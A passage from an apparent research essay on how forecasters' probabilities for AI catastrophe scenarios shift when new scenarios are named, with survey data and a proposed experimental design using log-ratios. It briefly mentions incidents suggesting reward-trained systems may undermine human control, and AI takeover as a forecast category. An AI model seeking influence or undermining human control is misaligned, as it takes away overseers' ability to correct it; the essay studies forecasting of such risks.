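| 2023 | Any AI takeover | No fixed date | 22% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
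| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life for people | One year | Perhaps 20% |

The September figures come from Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). In November, Christiano said the one-year risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

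The two 15% figures match by coincidence. The first had no fixed date and the second covered only three years, so he seems to have become far more worried, though much of the difference could come from a change in when he expected powerful AI. Someone who always put the eventual risk at 22% would assign little of it to the next three years if she expected powerful AI in the 2040s, but most of it if she expected powerful AI within months.

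Christiano's November interview gives a rough way to separate timing from danger. He told the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, his 10% estimate for such a takeover implies a risk of about 30% once superintelligence exists. That is not far above 22%, especially since he said in 2023 that his numbers had only half a significant figure and might be 33% one day and 66% the next. The 30% is probably too low, though, because the 10% allows for the chance that developers do slow down and the 1 in 3 does not.

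Christiano's stated reasons also suggest that he was responding to ordinary evidence. In September, he cited the recent growth in AI capabilities, the continued difficulty of alignment, and incidents suggesting that systems trained to maximise reward may undermine human control. In November, he cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming". He had already described systems that seek influence because training rewarded it in 2019, so he did not need to discover a new possibility to become more worried.

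Going from 4% to 10% in about ten weeks is a larger change than most people would make for a new scenario. Some of the change may come from loose wording, since 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio, and he could have said the same thing in September. Even so, the change shows how quickly ordinary evidence can move an estimate.

Differences in definition can matter as much. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems "calling the shots", with people no more able to stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. The 20% figure reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) was for people being unable to live normally because they were dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage. This outcome is broader, since misaligned systems could do enormous damage without taking over.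 The broader wording doubled the estimate within the same month.

The 2026 figures include no counterpart to the 24 points for failures without a takeover, so we can't compare takeover with anything else across the two dates. He might have raised only his estimate for takeover, or he might have raised all his risk estimates in proportion.

A more detailed breakdown does not necessarily solve the problem. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives two sets of probabilities for the same 11 claims about how AI could lead to doom. Some of the claims were more probable in the second set, but most of the increase in the final estimate came from a change of method. The earlier calculation had reduced the combined probability of the claims by more than a factor of ten, an adjustment the author later considered completely wrong. Someone who saw only the two totals could not have known how much of the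 increase came from the change of method.

### How much forecasters leave for "other"

Participants in the first urn experiment assigned almost no probability to prizes they had not seen, while AI safety researchers and professional forecasters assign much more to unlisted scenarios. In the 2020 survey, "other" had the highest median probability of any option, even though five scenarios were listed.

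However, much of that 20% was for possibilities people had already thought of. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, and Clarke and colleagues report that most of these had never appeared in a public write-up. A few were variations on scenarios already on the list, so their probability arguably belonged under those scenarios. The survey also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, including futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently short of its potential because it used AI badly. Many such futures would fit only under "other".

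A respondent could already have an unpublished scenario in mind and count it under "other", as Ana did for years with gradual disempowerment. Once a survey listed that scenario, the respondent could move its probability out of "other" without having learned of a new risk. Even a measured fall in "other" would therefore not show that awareness had grown.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, published a much longer list in October 2024. Seven members estimated the chance that various catastrophes would each directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. These are some of the results:

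| Catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| War | 23% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% |
| The unexpected | 21% |
| AI | 10% |
| Climate change | 2.5% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% |
| Volcanoes | 1% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% |

"The unexpected" meant anything not on the full list, which included even alien invasion and the shutdown of a simulated universe. Only four of the forecasters estimated it, giving 15%, 20%, 20% and 30%. One found it funny that the category ranked so high when they had "really tried to catalog everything that could plausibly go wrong". Another found it worrying because "Bayesianism breaks down when your categories are imperfect".

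These forecasters did not neglect "other" the way the students and mechanics did with the shorter fault tree. It is harder to say whether 21% is the right amount. One forecaster suggested checking how many past catastrophes would have been complete surprises. That would at least give a starting point that doesn't depend on what anyone can think of today.

AI already had its own category, though, so a catastrophe caused by AI in a way nobody had imagined would count under "AI" and not in the 21% for "the unexpected". Naming a new AI scenario would therefore refine the "AI" category without taking probability from "the unexpected". The definition of a catastrophe also excludes much of what people have worried about recently, because neither a coup nor a gradual loss of human influence has to kill a million people in one year.

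The categories overlap too. An AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. The probabilities therefore don't have to add up to 100%, and adding a category need not reduce any of the old ones. Suppose the forecasters named a new kind of catastrophe that had been part of "the unexpected", was independent of the rest of it and had a 3% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding the rest of "the unexpected" would be 79% divided by 97%, or 81.4%. "The unexpected" would fall from 21% to 18.6%, and the other entries would stay the same.

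Some forecasters also set aside probability for good outcomes they can't describe. One AI researcher compared their own estimates with Christiano's and gave 31% to doom, 36% to things turning out fine and 33% to outcomes that fitted none of their categories. If a new catastrophe scenario took its probability from that 33%, total AI risk would rise, even though every named possibility kept its old probability. If "other" covered only catastrophes, the total would stay the same. Two people can therefore both take a new scenario's probability from "other" and disagree about whether total risk rose.

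Clarke and colleagues, Ord and Samotsvety each measured some version of "other", but none of them measured it both before and after someone named a particular scenario. The only before-and-after measurements described so far are for coloured marbles. In those, "other" lost less probability than the new colour gained, and we do not know whether the same happens with AI scenarios.

### What AI safety leaders wanted to work on in 2026

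A more recent survey seems at first to show displacement. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on catastrophic risks, surveyed attendees. They published the results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. These respondents' median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the average was 34%.

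The organisers also asked whether the field should put more or fewer resources into each risk, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, which includes coups and permanent authoritarian rule, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Someone might conclude from these scores that the newer scenario had taken probability from the older one.

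But the answers are about priorities, which depend on more than probability. Suppose a respondent gives misaligned takeover 15% and human takeover 5%, and thinks 1,000 people work on the first and 50 on the second. If she judges the value of one more worker by dividing each probability by the number of people already working on that problem, human takeover scores almost seven times higher, although she considers it a third as likely. Priorities also depend on tractability, since adding people to a problem they can't help solve does little good.

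Some respondents reasoned this way. One wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. Another said their answers reflected which issues were most neglected. Neither comment implies that the respondent had changed any probability estimate.

The −0.14 also averages two groups that disagreed. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. Views on timing therefore seem to have mattered more than any general loss of interest in the scenario.

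One critic called the respondents an echo chamber, because the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas and then recommended memos by prominent figures, several of which called for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos appeared first and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that some had answered afterwards. The critic also found the question confusing, because respondents who imagined a fixed budget had to lower one item to raise another, while those who imagined a growing budget could ask for more of everything.

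If the memos did influence people, then reading about a scenario changed what they wanted to work on. That would be interesting, but it would not show which probabilities changed, because the survey did not ask how likely each kind of takeover was. Its question about extinction and disempowerment covered every cause, not only AI. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, which would exclude at least some futures in which a small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else.

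## What study could tell the patterns apart?

A study could tell the patterns apart by asking the same people for a full set of probabilities just before and just after they read about a new scenario. About 24 people would be enough to detect a shift of a quarter of one older scenario's probability to the new one. Distinguishing reverse Bayesianism from a rise in estimated risk that comes only from "no catastrophe" could require about 1,700 people, because the two predictions are close.

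### What to ask

Each participant would divide 100% among mutually exclusive outcomes: no AI catastrophe, two older scenarios A and B, and a catch-all. The second questionnaire would add the new scenario, N. The study needs B as well as A because a fall in A's probability could, by itself, have several explanations. It also needs a rule for mixed cases, such as counting a coup that leads to gradual disempowerment under whichever happens first.

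The catch-all has to mean the same thing both times, and it would work better as two boxes, one for "other routes I have in mind" and one for "routes I have not thought of". If the participant already had N in mind, the rule requires N's probability to come out of the first box. If N is new to her, the first box must keep its ratio to A and B, while the second can grow or shrink. With a single box, these two cases could look alike.

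Asking someone whether she has heard of N makes her aware of it, so participants could instead begin by listing every way they can think of for AI to cause a catastrophe. After giving their final estimates, they would say whether they had come across N before. Including a made-up name in that question would show who claims to recognise things they can't have heard of. Someone who recognises N but didn't list it may have forgotten it, so it would be safer to analyse her answers separately.

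Both sets of estimates should come from one sitting, to limit ordinary learning.

### Why use log-ratios?

Requiring percentages to add up to 100% creates negative correlations by itself, as Greenacre (2021) points out in *Compositional data analysis*. People who give N a lot will therefore tend to give A less, even if N has not displaced A. The percentages also depend on which categories the list includes, because the remaining values change if researchers drop some categories and rescale the rest to 100% (*The chiPower transformation*, 2022).

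The same problems arise with the hours in a day or the mix of microbes in the human body. In the 1980s the statistician John Aitchison proposed analysing the ratios between the parts, and taking their logarithms:

log(A/B) = log A − log B

If A is 4% and B is 2%, log(A/B) is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. Multiplying both by 0.97 doesn't change their ratio, so the log-ratio is still 0.693. Reverse Bayesianism predicts that A and B shrink in proportion, which would leave the log-ratio unchanged.

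Logarithms also put rises and falls on the same scale. If A starts out twice as probable as B, the ratio might double to 4 or halve to 1. The plain ratio changes by +2 or −1, but the log-ratio moves by 0.693 either way. Log-ratios would therefore be more stable than the plain ratios that Becker and colleagues averaged in their second urn experiment.

Log-ratios also make it easy to subtract the effect of ordinary learning. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) notes their resemblance to the log-odds in Bayes' rule. If news is twice as probable under B as under A, it lowers log(A/B) by 0.693 for everyone who accepts that ratio, whatever their starting point. A comparison group that saw the same news should move by the same amount.

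Here are the changes that each pattern predicts for the forecaster who began with 90% for no catastrophe, 4% for A, 2% for B and 4% for "other", and gave N 3%. The two "other" boxes are added together:

| Where N's probability comes from | Change in log(A/B) | Change in log(A/no catastrophe) | Change in log(A/other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Everything, in proportion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) "No catastrophe" only | 0 | +0.034 | 0 |
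| (c) "Other" only | 0 | 0 | +1.386 |
| (d) Scenario A only | −1.386 | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| (e) The older risks, in proportion | 0 | −0.357 | 0 |

No two rows are the same, so these log-ratios would be enough to identify the pattern if people answered with perfect precision.

### How many people would it take?

People's answers vary for reasons unrelated to N, so the number of participants depends on how large the change is compared with this noise. Suppose individual changes in a log-ratio have a standard deviation of 0.5. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real average change, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people they need is then approximately

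n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / change)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If A loses a quarter of its probability and B loses nothing, log(A/B) falls by 0.288, and the formula gives 24 people. This is a much milder displacement than the one in the table, where A loses three quarters.

| What the study has to detect | Change in log-ratio | People needed, standard deviation 0.5 | People needed, standard deviation 1 |
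|---|---|---|---|
| A loses a quarter, B loses nothing | 0.288 | 24 | 95 |
| N takes 3 points from the older risks only | 0.357 | 16 | 62 |
| N takes 3 points from "no catastrophe" only | 0.034 | About 1,700 | About 6,800 |
| N takes 20 points from "no catastrophe" only | 0.251 | 32 | 125 |

Judging by the urn data, 0.5 seems a reasonable guess, since the spread of individual changes in the first experiment was very roughly 0.3 to 0.6 on the log scale. But AI forecasts could easily be noisier, because someone who wavers between 1% and 2% for a scenario changes its log-ratio by 0.693 each time.

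The 1,700 is so large because 3 points is a small part of 90%. A more probable new scenario would lower it, as the last row shows, and so would a less extreme outcome. In its ninth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, leaving 38% for no such event. If a new scenario took 5 points from the 38%, log(A/no event) would rise by 0.141, and 99 people would be enough to detect the change. But people may reason differently about events they expect to happen than about remote catastrophes.

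### What if nothing changes?

If 24 people took part and their average log(A/B) didn't change significantly, that would not confirm reverse Bayesianism. If A had lost a tenth of its probability, a study of that size would miss the change about four times out of five. Even if the average change were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to +0.2, so the true ratio could have fallen or risen by about a fifth.

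An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the ratio changed by more than a negligible amount, and the researchers need evidence to reject it. Before collecting data, they choose the largest change they would consider negligible, say 0.1 in the log ratio in either direction, or about 10% of the ratio. If they can rule out both a larger fall and a larger rise, they have evidence that the ratio stayed roughly the same. With the same assumptions as before, this takes about 215 people if the true change is zero. To show that log(A/no catastrophe) moved by less than 0.034, they would need almost 1,900.

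Bayes factors can also provide support for "no change", but they depend on the alternative hypothesis it is compared with. Becker and colleagues used an alternative that assigns a 50% chance to effects larger than one standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an effect of that size would mean A gaining at least 65% relative to B or losing at least 39%. A real change of 0.034 is so much smaller that the Bayes factor from a modestly sized study would probably favor no change.

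A better test would compare the two predictions directly, zero for pattern (a) and 0.034 for pattern (b). The data would typically favour the true pattern by a factor of only 1.3 with 100 people and about 50 with 1,700.

As in the urn experiments, an average change near zero could hide individual changes in both directions. Researchers should therefore also check whether the changes vary more among people who read about a new scenario than among people who read nothing. If they don't, reading about the scenario probably isn't making people change their ratios in opposite directions.

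### Zeros and round numbers

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so anyone who gives A or B 0% has no log-ratio. Researchers often replace zeros with a small number, but the result depends on which number they choose. Suppose one of 24 participants lowers A from 1% to 0%. If the researchers replace the zero with 0.1%, this one answer lowers the group's average by 0.10. If they use 0.01%, the average falls by 0.19, which is two-thirds of the change the study is meant to detect.

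Leaving such people out would be worse, because someone who abandons A entirely after reading about N is the clearest case of displacement. She might also be following the generalised rule, which lets a discovery eliminate an old possibility. The study should count these people separately and ask them why they abandoned A.

*Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) argues for modelling the percentages directly instead of transforming them. Such a model could treat 0% as a small probability that the respondent had rounded down. But letting people answer in odds, such as 1 in 2,000, would be easier and would prevent most zeros. In the panel's ninth survey, the median estimates for an AI catastrophe ranged from 0.08% to 10%, depending on the date and the speed of progress, so whole percentages would be too coarse.

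Rounding to the nearest 5% is an even bigger problem. The forecaster in the example would first write 90% for no catastrophe, 5% for A, 0% for B and 5% for "other". After hearing of N, she would write 85% for no catastrophe, 5% for A, 0% for B, 5% for N and 5% for "other", whether she followed pattern (a) or pattern (b). Her log(A/no catastrophe) would appear to rise by 0.057, although the true change is zero under one pattern and 0.034 under the other.

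Rounding can also hide or exaggerate displacement. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5% and lowers A from 12% to 9% writes 10% both times. If they lower it from 8% to 6%, they write 10% and then 5%, a change of 0.693 in natural log terms instead of 0.288.

One remedy is to ask for total AI risk first and then have participants divide 100 points among the scenarios, assuming a catastrophe happens. If total risk is 10%, a scenario with a 4% probability gets 40 points, so participants can report small changes in it. This makes log(A/B) more precise, but not log(A/no catastrophe), which still depends on how finely people state the total.

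### An experiment with three groups

To separate awareness growth from the unpacking effect, some participants should read about a scenario they already know.

Researchers could first write two short scenarios, X and Y, that nobody has published. A month before the main session, each participant reads one of them, chosen at random. In the main session, everyone gives a first set of estimates. The researchers then divide them at random into three groups:

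| Group | What they read | Second questionnaire | What could change their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | The scenario they have not seen | Adds that scenario | Answering twice, naming, awareness growth |
| Known | The scenario they read a month ago | Adds that scenario | Answering twice, naming |
| Nothing | Nothing | Same as the first | Answering twice |

Comparing the New group with the Known group isolates the effect of awareness growth, because both see an extra scenario on the list but only the New group has discovered anything. Comparing the Known group with the Nothing group measures the effect of naming the extra scenario, including any tendency towards equal shares that comes from having one more box to fill in.

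Suppose average total risk starts at 10% in every group and ends at 13% in the New group, 12% in the Known group and 10.5% in the Nothing group. Awareness growth then accounts for 1 point (New minus Known) and naming for 1.5 points (Known minus Nothing). Without the Known group, researchers would have attributed all 2.5 points to awareness growth.

The preparatory session lets researchers randomise what participants already know. If they instead used gradual disempowerment and compared participants who had heard of it with those who hadn't, the two groups would probably differ in other ways, such as how worried they already were. With X and Y, each text is new to half the readers and familiar to the other half, so a difference in plausibility between the texts cancels out.

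A few people will forget what they read, so the study still needs the recognition question at the end. Naming may also have less effect on people who have had a month to think about the scenario, in which case part of the 1-point difference would come from naming.

Comparing two groups also takes more people, because both averages are uncertain. Detecting that A has lost a quarter of its probability takes about 48 people in each group, or 144 in total. Distinguishing pattern (a) from pattern (b) takes about 3,400 in each.

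### Why the text must not persuade

The texts should describe what happens in a scenario without arguing that it is likely, because an argument can change a ratio by itself. For example, an argument that gradual loss of control is likely could also count against sudden takeover. The researchers then couldn't tell whether the argument or the discovery had changed the ratio.

A persuasive text may also signal which answer the researchers hope for, so they should leave out probabilities, expert endorsements and any mention of A or B. Before the study, a separate group of readers could judge whether X or Y gives any reason to think A more or less likely than B. If either does, the researchers should rewrite it.

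The study could also test persuasion by adding a fourth group that reads the new scenario together with the argument for it. The difference between this group and the New group would show what the argument adds.

### Could an existing panel do it?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already has much of what this study would need. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public completed at least one of the panel's first three surveys. The surveys are roughly monthly, which suits a design with a month between sessions. Some questions require answers that add up to 100%. In the ninth survey, the institute also calculated each respondent's own ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk, instead of relying on the ratio of the medians.

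The panel is large enough to test for displacement. The Forecasting Research Institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters over nine months. Splitting them into three groups of 88 would be enough to detect A losing about a fifth of its probability. But the finest comparison needs 3,400 people per group, far more than any group on the panel has. With the 1,400 members of the public split into three, a study could distinguish pattern (a) from pattern (b) only for a new scenario that people gave about 8%.

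Members of the public may be better participants for real scenarios, since fewer of them will have heard of deceptive alignment. They may also be more prone to partition dependence. A study of experts would need a plausible scenario that is unfamiliar to them. Finding one may be possible, because respondents to the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers described many scenarios that had never appeared in a public write-up.

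Each survey has only five or six questions, and the median expert already spends 44 minutes on it, so the experiment would probably replace most of a regular survey. The panel's accuracy prizes wouldn't help much, because for decades nobody will be able to score a forecast about 2100.

The study would also need to ask directly for the probability of each option. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a question about the speed of AI progress that instead asked what percentage of panelists would choose each option in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be slow might still answer 60% for "slow" because she expects 60% of panelists to choose it. Log-ratios of such answers would not test reverse Bayesianism.

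The test could also be run within a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasons after each one, and may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three. A study that split 214 experts into three groups of about 71 could also detect A losing about a fifth of its probability.

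However, that study's questions could not test the rule. For each of 24 risks separately, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Eighteen of the risks received at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, which adds up to at least 180%. The study also had no single figure for "no catastrophe". Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so many would have given no number for A or for B.

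The feedback between rounds would cause more trouble. Saeri and colleagues showed participants charts of everyone's answers and the written reasons for them. This helps to find out whether experts can agree, but the reasons could persuade participants to change their answers. The organisers also pre-filled each participant's earlier answers in later rounds, so her ratios would stay the same if she did nothing, as with the button in the second urn experiment.

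A Delphi study could still include the experiment if participants did the reading and gave both sets of estimates in the first round, before seeing the group's answers. They would have to do the preparatory reading a month earlier, and the second questionnaire would have to start blank. Later rounds could then measure how much the estimates changed after participants read each other's arguments.
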